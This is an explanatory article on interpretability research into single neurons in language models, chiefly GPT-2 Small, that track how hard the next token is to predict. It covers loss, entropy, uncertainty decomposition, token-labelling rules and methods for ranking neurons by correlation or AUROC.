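# Neurons that track how hard the next token is to predict in language models

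## Neurons, predictions and loss

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and after each one it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Some of these predictions are close to certain, but many are not. Researchers have found single neurons whose activity rises or falls with how hard the next token is to predict. Most of the evidence comes from small models with public weights, especially GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019.

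Ecosyste.ms' *llm_surprisal* (2024), the page of a small command-line tool, lists GPT-2 Small's results for each token in the sentence "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" (a trick question, since the ark was Noah's). The model gave "Moses" a probability of about 1 in 2,500. It splits "ark" into two tokens. It gave the first, "ar", a probability of about 1 in 310 and then gave "k" 99.9%, so the difficulty dropped sharply in the middle of the word. The question is whether any single one of GPT-2 Small's 36,864 neurons registers that drop and, if one does, whether its activity affects the rest of the model.

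### From a token to a neuron

GPT-2 Small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. For each token in the text, it looks up a vector of 768 numbers and adds another vector for the token's place in the sequence. The sum starts the residual stream, the running vector that each position carries through the model's twelve layers. Each layer has an attention block followed by an MLP (the feed-forward block), and each block computes an update from the current vector and adds it back.

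Attention moves information between positions. An attention head at position t takes a weighted sum over the residual streams at positions up to and including t, never later ones, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out. The MLP has no such reach. It works on one position at a time, and *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) credits it for that reason with most of the work of extracting features from the text. Its formula in GPT-2 is

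MLP(x) = W_out·GELU(W_in·x + b_in) + b_out

where x is the residual stream at that position after a normalising step (described below). W_in has 3,072 rows, one per neuron. Each row forms a dot product with x, a bias shifts the result, and the function GELU then bends it: large positive numbers pass through almost unchanged and large negative ones come out near zero, so that 2 becomes about 1.95 and −2 becomes about −0.05. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation at that position. W_out holds one fixed vector of 768 numbers for each neuron. The MLP multiplies each neuron's vector by its activation, sums all 3,072 of them, and adds the total to the residual stream.

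A neuron therefore reads for a fixed pattern and writes in a fixed direction, with one number at each position for how strongly it writes. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes the pattern as a key and the direction as a value, an interpretation that goes back to Geva and colleagues (2021).

The GELU activation gives a reason to study single neurons rather than arbitrary directions in the 3,072-dimensional space they span. Without GELU, someone could rotate the 3,072 coordinates, undo the rotation in W_out, and have exactly the same model with completely different neurons. GELU acts on each coordinate separately, so this doesn't work when it is present, and Ferrando and colleagues conclude that individual neurons are more likely to mean something on their own. Many neurons still respond to several unrelated things.

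In newer models with the Llama-type MLP that *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) describes, a neuron's activation is the product of two linear projections of x, only one of which passes through a nonlinear function. A GELU neuron's activation never falls below about −0.17, but this product can be strongly negative, so "more active" could mean either a higher value or a larger magnitude.

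### From the residual stream to a probability

GPT-2 applies layer normalisation (LayerNorm) before each block reads the residual stream and once more after the last layer. LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift to each coordinate. Llama models use a variant, RMSNorm, that leaves out the subtraction. After the final normalisation, the unembedding matrix turns the vector's 768 numbers into 50,257 scores called logits, one per vocabulary token. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials.

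Suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to every logit leaves these probabilities unchanged, because the common factor cancels. Halving every logit changes them to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, so A still leads, but by less. The division in the final LayerNorm similarly rescales all the logits together. Entropy neurons make the residual stream longer in a direction the unembedding nearly ignores, which can flatten the whole prediction without favouring any token.

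Researchers can also apply the unembedding to any vector in the residual stream, including the one a neuron writes, and sort the results to see which tokens' scores that vector raises or lowers. This method leaves out the rescaling just described.

### Loss, entropy and perplexity

The per-token loss, or surprisal, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Calvin University's course notebook *Logits and Perplexity in Causal Language Models* has two examples from GPT-2 Small. After "To be or not to", the model gives "be" a probability of 96.4%, so the loss is 0.04 if "be" follows. After "This weekend I plan to", the most likely next token is "go" at 5.8%, with "take", "attend" and "visit" close behind, and the loss is 2.85 if "go" follows. These losses are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Some tools use base 2 and report the loss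 in bits, which are smaller units, so the 11.29 bits for "Moses" above equal 7.83 nats.

Output entropy is the loss the model would expect if its own probabilities were right. It is the average of the losses on all possible next tokens, each weighted by its probability:

H = −Σ p(v)·ln p(v), summed over the vocabulary

In the three-token example, the losses are 0.41 if A comes, 1.41 if B comes and 2.41 if C comes, and their weighted average is 0.83 nats. After the halving, the average is 1.02 nats. The published probabilities for the two prompts in the notebook are enough to bound the entropy. After "This weekend I plan to", it is at least 2.85 nats, because that is the loss for "go" and no other token has a smaller one. The entropy after "To be or not to" is at most about 0.54 nats, the value it would have if the remaining 3.6% of the probability were spread evenly over the rest of the vocabulary.

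Perplexity is the exponential of the mean loss over a stretch of text. One can think of it as the number of equally likely options the model was choosing among, so a fair coin has perplexity 2 and a fair die 6. The Moses sentence has 13 predicted tokens (the first is not predicted because nothing comes before it), with a mean loss of 4.28 nats and a perplexity of about 72. Perplexity is little help in studying individual tokens because it comes from one average over all of them, including "Moses" and "k".

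Loss and entropy are fairly close on average. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, compared mean loss and mean entropy over long contexts and found them close in three of four models. In the fourth, Qwen3 8B, entropy was systematically lower than loss, a sign of overconfidence. Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, also found only a small gap in larger Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.1 models, but they add that matching averages do not show that the probabilities match real frequencies. Loss and entropy can still differ widely at a single token, because a confident but wrong prediction has low entropy and very high loss.

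Ordinary text gives a neuron a wide range of entropy to track. In OLMo 2 1B, Scheibner and colleagues saw a peak of almost perfectly predictable tokens near zero entropy, and the peak grew as the model had more preceding text. At the other end, *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) reports a non-negligible number of contexts in web text where Llama-3.1-8B's entropy exceeds 5. An entropy of 5 is equivalent to a choice among about 148 equally likely tokens if the unit is nats, or 32 if it is bits.

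### Which position a loss belongs to

A neuron's activation at position t depends only on tokens 1 to t, but the loss at position t also depends on token t+1, so no neuron can track the loss itself.

An example in the PyPI documentation of the Python package *surprisal* runs GPT-2 on "The cat is on the mat" and on the same sentence ending in "hat" or "pizza". The shared words have identical surprisals in all three sentences. The surprisal of the last word is 7.24 for "mat", 8.21 for "pizza" and 9.96 for "hat". The model predicts this word at the second "the", where every neuron's activation and the output entropy are the same in all three sentences, and only the loss differs because it depends on which word actually follows.

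A neuron can track only the expected loss given the text so far, which limits how well it can predict the actual loss. If the model's probabilities were exactly right, its output entropy would be the best possible forecast of the loss, and no neuron could correlate with the loss more strongly than entropy does. Real models' probabilities are slightly off, so a neuron that marks contexts where the model is overconfident could do better than entropy, by an amount that has to be measured.

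The convention is also easy to get wrong in code. Ecosyste.ms prints the 11.29 bits in the row for "Moses", but the corresponding activations are at the previous word, "did". At "Moses" itself, the token is already part of the input, so a neuron there might be reacting to how unexpected the token was rather than anticipating a hard prediction. An indexing error of one position is enough to confuse the two.

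### Four measurements

The correlation between a neuron's activation and the loss at the same positions ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the two follow a straight line. Its square is the share of the variation in loss that a straight-line fit on the activation accounts for.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn hard token has a higher activation than a randomly drawn easy one. Computing it requires tokens already labeled hard or easy, for instance by a threshold on the loss. Random guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC of 0.2 is as informative as 0.8, because flipping the sign of the activation turns one into the other.

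A probe is a small model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a quantity from a network's activations. If a probe on the residual stream predicts the loss well, the residual stream contains information about the loss in an easily readable form, but later parts of the network may not use it.

To ablate a component, researchers replace its activation with zero or with its average over many tokens, then compare the model's output before and after. The calculation is simple for a neuron in the last layer. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) subtract the neuron's actual activation from its average, multiply the result by the neuron's output vector, and add that to the final residual stream. The choice between zero and the average matters most for neurons that are nearly always on, because setting one of them to zero also removes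 a roughly constant contribution that the rest of the network may depend on.

### Correlating, affecting, directing

The weakest claim about a neuron is that its activation correlates with how hard the next token is to predict. This correlation can be a by-product of the neuron responding to some simple feature of the text. For example, the activation of a neuron that responds to full stops will correlate with loss because the first word of a new sentence is hard to predict, and it would do so even if the neuron's output vector were all zeros.

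Showing that a neuron affects the prediction requires an intervention, normally an ablation, and the effect can be the opposite of what the correlation suggests. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each repeated once. In the second copy, the loss fell because the model could continue the text from the first, and the activation of one last-layer neuron rose. When they held its activation in the second copy down to its average from the first, the output entropy fell by up to 70%, which showed that the neuron had been spreading the prediction out. From the correlation alone, it would look like a neuron for easy tokens, and one might guess that it makes the model more confident.

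The strongest claim is that later parts of the model process a token differently because a particular neuron was active. Showing this requires changing the neuron's activation and finding a change in what later blocks compute, beyond the neuron's direct effect on the logits. Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, describes GPT-2 Small's MLPs as routing tokens along different paths, but also notes that all 3,072 neurons in a layer compute their activations for every token.

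The architecture limits which neurons could direct other parts of the model. Neurons in the same MLP are computed in parallel from the same input, so none of them can switch another on or off. Only the final LayerNorm and the unembedding follow the last MLP, so on a fixed text a last-layer neuron has no later attention block or MLP to direct. When the model generates text, a last-layer neuron can still affect later steps by changing which token is output, but so can any neuron that affects the prediction, whether or not it is related to difficulty.

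## How to decide which tokens are easy and which are hard

To find out whether a neuron is more active on hard tokens, a researcher first needs a rule for labelling tokens hard or easy. They can compute three scores from a single prediction: the realised loss (the loss on the token that actually came next), the output entropy, and the logit gap, which is the top token's logit minus the runner-up's. This gap equals ln(p₁/p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the softmax probabilities of those two tokens.

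The three scores often disagree, as four made-up predictions show:

| Predicted probabilities | Entropy | Logit gap | Possible losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.04 | 0.69 | 0.69 or 1.39 |
| 0.1, and eighteen tokens at 0.05 | 2.93 | 0.69 | 2.30 or 3.00 |
| 0.99, and ten tokens at 0.001 | 0.08 | 6.90 | 0.01 or 6.91 |
| a thousand tokens at 0.001 | 6.91 | 0 | 6.91 |

If a model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, then with a cut-off at a loss of 1 nat, the same context would count as easy if the first token came next and hard if either of the others did. Entropy is the same in all three cases because it is calculated from the probabilities alone, before the next token is known.

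The logit gap is also fixed in advance, but it measures only how close the two most likely tokens are. The first two predictions both have a gap of 0.69, though the second has nearly three times the entropy of the first. When two tokens split the probability evenly, the gap is zero, the lowest possible value, which indicates the greatest difficulty, but the entropy is only 0.69.

### Open contexts and confident errors

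A model that assigns a probability of 0.001 to the actual next token has a loss of 6.9. If it spread its probability evenly over a thousand tokens, the context allowed many continuations and a high loss is expected. If it put 99% on a different token, it made a confident error. The loss is the same in both cases, but the entropy is 6.91 in the first and 0.08 in the second.

Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, found that the difference matters when fine-tuning a model. They call tokens with both low entropy and low probability "Confident Conflicts", for instance where the model predicts "ball" but the training text has "truncated icosahedron". When they excluded tokens in the lowest 15% on both measures from the loss, the model kept much more of its general ability. In a later version, they weighted each token's loss by its entropy. Ordinary fine-tuning on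 maths lowered Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average score on three general benchmarks by 4.6 points, while the weighted version lowered it by 1.0.

Entropy is also a flawed measure of difficulty, because it counts a choice among interchangeable words as difficult. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) gives the filler word "umm" as an example of a token at a high-entropy position that carries almost no content. A more important problem when searching for neurons is that entropy is low when the model is confidently wrong, so a neuron that follows entropy will activate weakly at some of the highest losses in the text.

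Even a perfect forecast would not correlate perfectly with the realised loss, and varentropy quantifies the shortfall. Varentropy is the variance of the loss under the model's own probabilities. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) lists it beside entropy among signals for picking out informative positions. It is 0.12 for the prediction (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and zero for the thousand equally likely tokens, where every outcome has the same loss. If a model's probabilities are exactly right, the variance of the loss over a text equals the variance of the entropy plus the mean varentropy. Suppose the model predicts (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) at half the positions in such a text and is certain at the other half. Entropy then correlates with loss at 0.90, the highest correlation any neuron could reach.

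### Averages over a token type

Another approach is to give the label to a vocabulary entry and apply it wherever that entry occurs. Fadaee and Monz (2018), in *Back-Translation Sampling by Targeting Difficult Words in Neural Machine Translation*, did this to choose extra training sentences for a translation system. They computed the mean loss of each token type y over its n occurrences in the training data:

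mean loss(y) = (1/n) · Σ −ln p(y | context), summed over the occurrences of y

A token type counted as difficult if its mean loss exceeded a threshold. A stricter rule was also tried, which required the standard deviation of the losses to exceed a second threshold as well, because a token with ten occurrences might have a high loss in two and a low loss in eight. If those losses are 6 and 0.5, the mean is 1.6 and the standard deviation is 2.2. A token with a loss of 1.6 every time has the same mean but a standard deviation of zero, so it has no particular contexts worth targeting.

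Considering the spread as well as the mean loss added little in practice. On the 2017 German-to-English test, extra sentences chosen at random gave a BLEU score (a measure of overlap with a human translation) of 30.8. Choosing by mean loss raised it to 32.1, and choosing by mean and spread gave 31.9. The two rules also scored close together on the other seven test sets, where mean loss alone usually matched or beat the combination. Choosing rare words did nearly as well, at 31.4, because most types with a high mean loss are also infrequent. Any study of hard tokens has to deal with this confounder.

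The larger problem for studying neurons is that an average for each token type ignores context. The "k" that GPT-2 Small predicted with 99.9% confidence after "ar" gets the same label as an unpredictable "k".

### Lack of knowledge and text that is open by nature

A model can be uncertain about the next token because it lacks knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) or because the text could continue in several ways (aleatoric uncertainty). Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, illustrate this with Sweden's Lake Vänern. The next token after "Vänern is the largest lake in" is largely settled, so a model that is uncertain there lacks knowledge. But if the text is only "Vänern is", many continuations are natural, and no amount of training would remove the uncertainty.

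The expected loss splits exactly into these two parts. Write p for the true probabilities of the next token in a context and q for the model's. Then

expected loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q), where KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v)·ln(p(v)/q(v))

The entropy of the true distribution, H(p), is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The rest is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from predicting with q when the truth is p, which is zero only if the two agree. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that the loss approaches H(p) as the model and data grow without limit but never falls below it.

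Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 to three possible next tokens. If those are the true probabilities, its expected loss is 1.04 nats, all of it irreducible. If the preceding text makes the first token certain, its expected loss is 0.69 nats, all of it reducible. The model's output is the same in both cases, so no score computed from that output alone (entropy, gap or varentropy) can distinguish them.

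Good calibration doesn't solve the problem either. A model is calibrated if tokens it gives a 70% probability occur 70% of the time, and for a fully calibrated model the mean loss equals the mean entropy. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) point out in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* that a model could ignore the context, always predict the overall frequencies of tokens, and still be perfectly calibrated. Its entropy would be the same at every position, while its loss varied with the text. A neuron in that model that responded to the context could easily forecast the loss better than output entropy does. So a neuron that forecasts loss better than entropy doesn't show that the model is miscalibrated, because the neuron may carry information that the output doesn't use.

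### Comparison with another model

The true next-token probabilities are unknown for ordinary text, so Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model's predictions in their place. They ran a small and a large model from the same family over the same text. Where the small model was uncertain and the large one had an entropy near zero, they attributed the small model's uncertainty to lack of knowledge. Where both were uncertain, they treated the text as having several plausible continuations. In Wikipedia passages given to LLaMA models with 7 and about 30 billion parameters, the tokens on which only the smaller model was uncertain tended to be dates, names of people and technical terms.

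Linear probes on a small model's activations could predict when a large model would be confident, with an AUROC above 0.9 on Wikipedia. The same probes had an AUROC above 0.8 on other kinds of text, such as code. The small model's activations therefore contain some information about whether a token is hard for both models or only for the small one.

The labels are rough. The large model hasn't learned every fact, so tokens that depend on facts neither model has learned are labelled open. If the large model had memorised a passage, open tokens in it could be labelled knowable, so the researchers used Wikipedia articles created after the LLaMA models' training data ended. They also didn't try to label mixed cases, although a token can easily be both open and dependent on something the small model hasn't learned well.

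Work on training data compares losses instead of entropies. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, trained a reference model on a small set of high-quality text and defined the excess loss of a token as

excess loss = loss of the model in training − loss of the reference model

A token with losses of 6.9 and 6.8 under the two models has an excess loss of only 0.1, so the rule skips it as unpredictable for both. A token with losses of 3.0 and 0.5 has an excess of 2.5 and looks learnable. Training only on the tokens with the highest excess loss (60% of tokens for a 1.1-billion-parameter model and 70% for a 7-billion one) raised average accuracy on maths benchmarks by 16.5 and 10.4 points, respectively, over ordinary training on the same corpus. Excess loss helps identify what a model could still learn, but as a general measure of difficulty it gives low scores both to trivial tokens and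 to tokens that neither model can predict.

Lin and colleagues tracked the losses of about 320,000 tokens while TinyLlama-1B trained on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text. The loss stayed low for 51% of the tokens, fell for 26%, rose for 12% and stayed high for 11%. The researchers suggest that the loss in the last group is mostly irreducible.

That reading may be too quick. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained models of up to 6 billion parameters and found that the loss on a single token tends to sit on a plateau, drop sharply, and settle on a lower plateau. They fitted this curve to each token's loss:

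loss(a) ≈ final level + drop · [1 − σ(λ(a − τ))]

where a is the point in training, σ is the S-shaped logistic function, λ is the steepness of the drop and τ is the moment at its centre. The same token dropped at a similar time in independent runs, so τ is a plausible measure of difficulty in its own right. Some tokens dropped late and some never did within the run. In a short run, a late-learning token looks exactly like an irreducible one.

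More recent methods try to avoid using a reference model, which has to be trained separately on suitable data. *ssToken* (2025) describes how the use of excess loss carried over from pretraining to fine-tuning, where it still required a reference model. *ESLM* (2025) instead selects training tokens by the model's own loss or entropy, but can then no longer distinguish learnable tokens from noise.

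Ravanbakhsh and colleagues looked at disagreement between similar models, such as models trained from different random seeds. Where the models disagree, at least some of the difficulty must be reducible, because they can't all match the true probabilities. Agreement is less informative because models with the same architecture and data share many of their errors, and averaging their predictions doesn't remove those errors.

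### The coming token and the token just read

At any position a model is about to predict one token and has just read another, which may itself have been unexpected. With x_t for the token at position t and p_t for the prediction made there, the two quantities are

coming loss = −ln p_t(x_{t+1})

past surprise = −ln p_{t−1}(x_t)

The surprise at the current token and the loss on the next one can be very different. At "ar" in the Moses sentence, the first is 5.74 nats and the second is 0.001. If a neuron fires there because "ar" was unexpected, correct code counts it as active before an easy token. Code that is off by one pairs the activation with 5.74 instead, which makes the neuron look like an excellent predictor of difficulty.

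The notation makes it easy to use the prediction from the wrong position. Torrielli and colleagues define p_t as the prediction for the next token and x_t as the token observed at position t, but write surprisal as −log p_t(x_t). Taken literally, this formula uses the probability that the next token will be x_t again. Their description, that the observed token was improbable, fits p_{t−1}(x_t), the probability the model gave x_t before seeing it.

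Correct indexing is still not enough, because past surprise and coming entropy really are related. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, took fixed contexts in Llama-3.1-70B, appended either a likely or an unlikely token, and measured the entropy of the next prediction. With H for the entropy before the token was added, S for the surprise at that token and ΔH for the change in entropy, they found roughly

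ΔH/H ≈ a·(S − H)/H + β

The slope a was positive and similar in all three settings tested. On web text, β was near zero, so entropy rose after tokens that were more surprising than expected and fell after tokens that were less surprising. With chat formatting, β was strongly negative, and entropy fell even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. A neuron that responds only to the token just read will therefore also correlate with the difficulty of the next one. Researchers have to fit the neuron's activation to both at once to tell which one it tracks.

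G. and Lindsey also found that the direction that tracks output entropy differs from the one that controls it, at least in the model they studied. They sorted residual stream activations at layer 21 by past surprise and by output entropy, and in both cases the averages formed an ordered curve. Pushing the activations towards the high-surprise end raised the output entropy, while pushing them along the entropy curve barely changed it.

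### Difficulty inside a looped model

Yu, So and Park (2026), in *LoopCD*, define difficulty by how a prediction develops inside the model. They studied looped language models, which send the residual stream through the same layers many times. Huginn-0125, their main example, has two ordinary layers, then a block of four that runs 32 times, then two more. They read out logits after every pass and followed the token that led at the end. Its margin at pass i is its logit minus the highest logit of any other token:

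m_i = z_i(winner) − max z_i(other tokens)

A token is hard if the final value of this margin is more than 1.5 below its highest earlier value, and easy otherwise. By this rule, about 89.3% of generated tokens are easy.

The rule counts a token as hard if the margin between the top two candidates falls from its peak, however large the final margin is. If the margin peaks at 8 and ends at 6, the token is hard, although the winner still leads the runner-up by odds of about 400 to 1. If the margin rises slowly to 0.1 by the last pass, the token is easy, although the two candidates are almost level. Hard tokens did have higher entropy on average. In solutions to maths problems, they were often numbers, arithmetic operators, punctuation, or words such as "The" and "So" at the start of a step.

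Yu and colleagues tested whether these tokens matter by taking answers that Huginn had got right and changing up to five tokens in each. They drew the replacements from the model's top three candidates at that position. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, changing hard tokens made 52.9% of the answers wrong, and changing easy ones made 31.3% wrong. On StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions, the figures were 71.9% and 25.9%.

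These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers kept the rest of each answer fixed. A changed number in the middle of a calculation could not affect later steps, since the model never recomputed them. A replacement could make an answer wrong only if it changed the final answer or broke the format required for scoring. The gap may mostly reflect where hard tokens occur in the text.

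In a second experiment, the generated text was allowed to change. The researchers subtracted a fraction of the logits at an early pass from the final logits, which penalises tokens the model favoured too soon. Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K was 33.21% without this correction, 35.71% when it was applied only to hard tokens (10.7% of the total), and 34.65% when it was applied only to easy tokens (89.0%). The gain per corrected token was therefore larger for hard tokens, but the two results differ by about 14 problems out of 1,319.

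Using the rule to study neurons also risks being circular. The rule sorts tokens by what happens during the model's computation, so a finding that the computation differs between the tokens it classes as hard and easy partly follows from how they were sorted.

### Where to put the cut-off

A median split labels the higher-scoring half of the tokens hard, whatever their scores. The two groups are equal in size, but what counts as hard depends entirely on the sample. In G. and Lindsey's measurements, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 1.74 nats on web text and 0.02 on its own chat replies. A median split of the replies would label a token hard even if the model gave 99.5% probability to one candidate and the rest to a single alternative, since the entropy is 0.03 nats. A fixed cut-off at 1 nat instead produces unequal groups, because it labels most of the web text hard but almost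 none of the replies.

The same problem arises when a model changes during training. A fixed entropy threshold selects fewer and fewer tokens as the model grows more confident, so *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) recommends selecting a fixed share of each generated answer, such as the tenth of its tokens with the highest entropy. However, this method selects the same share even from an answer with no difficult tokens. To compare models of different sizes, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a single reference model to sort tokens into difficulty bins, so that each bin held the same tokens for every model.

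Keeping only the easiest and hardest tokens raises a neuron's AUROC without any change in the neuron itself. Suppose a neuron's activation and the loss follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.3, so the neuron accounts for 9% of the variation in loss. (Real losses are more skewed than this.) Its AUROC is 0.64 with a median split, but about 0.78 if the researcher compares only the hardest tenth of tokens with the easiest tenth. Ahdritz and colleagues also left a gap between their two classes, to avoid ambiguous tokens near the boundary, and they call this the easiest variant of their task. An AUROC from extremes can show that a signal exists, but it isn't comparable with one from a median split.

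A continuous score uses every token and needs no threshold. Diao and colleagues switched to a continuous score partly because their results were sensitive to where they put a hard cut-off. However, a plain correlation with loss gives great weight to a few tokens with very high losses, which a rank correlation avoids. Either kind of correlation can also miss a neuron that stays silent over most of the range and fires only at the top. Plotting the average activation in ten or twenty bins of the score would reveal such a neuron and show whether a median split had cut through the flat part of the curve.

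## How to find neurons that follow the loss

To find neurons that follow the loss, a researcher runs the model over some text, records each neuron's activation and the loss on the next token at each position, and ranks the neurons by how closely their activation is related to the loss. It is harder to know whether to trust the top-ranked neurons, because among tens of thousands, some will rank high by luck and others because they respond to something trivial, such as the start of a passage.

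### From text to a ranking

The text should come from many separate documents. If a sample contains one long football report that is unusually hard to predict, any neuron that responds to football will seem to follow the loss. Sample sizes vary widely in studies of single neurons. Stolfo and colleagues used 25,600 tokens of web text to measure the effects of last-layer neurons in GPT-2 Small. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) used 100 million tokens to find neurons that activate on the same inputs in models trained from different random seeds.

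Storing every activation is impractical for a sample that large. GPT-2 Small's 36,864 activations take up about 74 kilobytes per token at 16-bit precision, or more than 7 terabytes for 100 million tokens. Fortunately, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation doesn't require storing them. With a for a neuron's activation at a position, L for the loss on the next token and n for the number of positions,

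r = (n·ΣaL − Σa·ΣL) / √[(n·Σa² − (Σa)²)·(n·ΣL² − (ΣL)²)]

To compute the Pearson correlation between a neuron's activation a and the loss L, a program needs only three running totals per neuron (Σa, Σa² and ΣaL) and two for the loss (ΣL and ΣL²). AUROC and rank correlation depend on how the activations rank by size, so the program must store every activation, or at least a fine histogram for each neuron.

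The analysis should leave out the first few positions of each passage. The model has almost no context there, so the loss is high, and many neurons respond to the start of a passage itself. Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 such neurons and found others in the first three layers whose activation depends on position in the text. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023), a study of the OPT models, excluded the beginning-of-text marker from some of its calculations because many neurons activated mostly on that token.

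Even a single position can distort the ranking. If a neuron is on for a share q of tokens and off for the rest, its correlation with loss is

r = d·√(q(1 − q))

where d is the mean loss when the neuron is on minus the mean loss when it is off, in standard deviations of the loss. Suppose a neuron is on only at the first position, where the loss is 3 standard deviations higher than elsewhere. Its correlation is 0.09 in passages of 1,024 tokens and 0.26 in passages of 128 tokens, although all it detects is the start of the passage.

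There is no standard number of positions to drop. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates output entropy only after the sixth position. Gurnee and colleagues used only the second half of the context in one experiment, to avoid spurious effects from short contexts. Loss also tends to keep falling as the context grows, so it helps to subtract each position's average loss from the individual losses there.

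The researcher then scores every neuron and ranks them by the absolute value of their scores, so that neurons that become inactive before hard tokens count too. Finally, the researcher measures the top few neurons again on fresh text, which has to come from different documents. Tokens in the same document share a topic and a style, so a neuron that scored well on half of them by luck will probably score well on the other half too.

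### When correlation and AUROC disagree

Three made-up neurons show how the two scores work. The table gives their activations before six tokens with losses from 0.1 to 6.0 nats. For the AUROC, a token counts as hard if its loss is above 1 nat.

| Neuron | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | Correlation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.92 | 1.0 |
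| B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.79 | 0.67 |

For neuron A, the mean loss is 2.15 and the mean activation is 0.55. The products of each token's two deviations from these means add up to 6.015. The squared deviations add up to 28.615 for the losses and 1.495 for the activations, and the square root of the product of these two sums is 6.54. The correlation is 6.015 divided by 6.54, or 0.92. The AUROC is 1.0 because each of the three hard tokens has a higher activation than each of the three easy ones.

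Neuron B has the same activations as A, but on the hard tokens they fall as the loss rises. Its AUROC is still 1.0, since AUROC doesn't depend on the order within a group, but its correlation drops to 0.55. Neuron C fires only before the hardest token. That token's loss is so far from the mean that the correlation is still fairly high, at 0.79, but C's AUROC is only 0.67 because it is silent before the other two hard tokens, just as it is before the easy ones.

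AUROC also depends on the cut-off. If only losses above 3 nats count as hard, the token with a loss of 2.0 counts as easy. Neuron A's activation is 0.9 before that token but 0.7 before one of the remaining hard tokens, so its AUROC falls to 0.875 while its correlation stays at 0.92.

Six tokens are far too few for a real search. Even if activations and losses were unrelated and normally distributed, about 350 of GPT-2 Small's neurons would have a correlation of at least 0.92 in absolute value.

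### What researchers have measured so far

A short search found no study that ranks a model's neurons by their correlation with loss or output entropy and reports the coefficients. The closest results are about groups of neurons, artificial text, or units other than neurons.

When Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small repeated passages, the activation of neuron 2378 rose as the loss fell. Three of the other five last-layer neurons they followed also changed substantially in average activation. These are differences between averages in a special setting, so the relationship between a neuron's activation and the loss could be weaker or have the opposite sign in ordinary text.

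Gurnee and colleagues describe neurons in a GPT-2 Medium model that lower the probability of a set of tokens, such as years. These neurons fire far more often when the next token is in the set. The researchers suspect that the neurons fire when such a token is plausible but not certain. A neuron that suppresses years would probably be related to the loss, but only in contexts where a year might come next.

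Other work counts active neurons instead of examining each one. *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?* (2025) had Qwen3-4B-Think generate 64 answers to each problem from a mathematics competition and divided the answers into chunks. Chunks with more active neurons had higher average entropy. This relationship with the total count could hold even if no single neuron followed entropy closely.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports correlation coefficients for features from a sparse autoencoder instead of for neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many learned features. The paper correlated 24,576 features from layer 6 of GPT-2 Small with whether an answer was correct. After correction for the number of tests, 307 features had a significant correlation. The strongest was 0.238 in absolute value, which accounts for less than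 6% of the variation. Linear probes, which can combine many directions, accounted for more than 35%. Correctness is not the same as loss, but if information about loss is spread out in a similar way, even the best neuron will account for only a small part of the variation in loss.

### Four ways to choose neurons

Besides using correlation, researchers can choose neurons for closer study by comparing firing rates on easy and hard tokens, ablating each neuron and measuring the rise in loss, or looking for a pattern in the weights. Which neurons they find depends on the method.

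Ranking neurons by correlation favours those that are often active. Under the formula above for on-off neurons, a neuron that is on for half of all tokens has a correlation of 0.1 if the mean loss is 0.2 standard deviations higher when it is on. A neuron that is on for one token in a thousand has a correlation of only 0.06 if the mean loss is 2 standard deviations higher when it is on. The rare neuron ranks lower, although it is a much better sign of a hard token when it fires. The ranking will also include neurons that merely respond to full stops or other features that tend to precede hard tokens.

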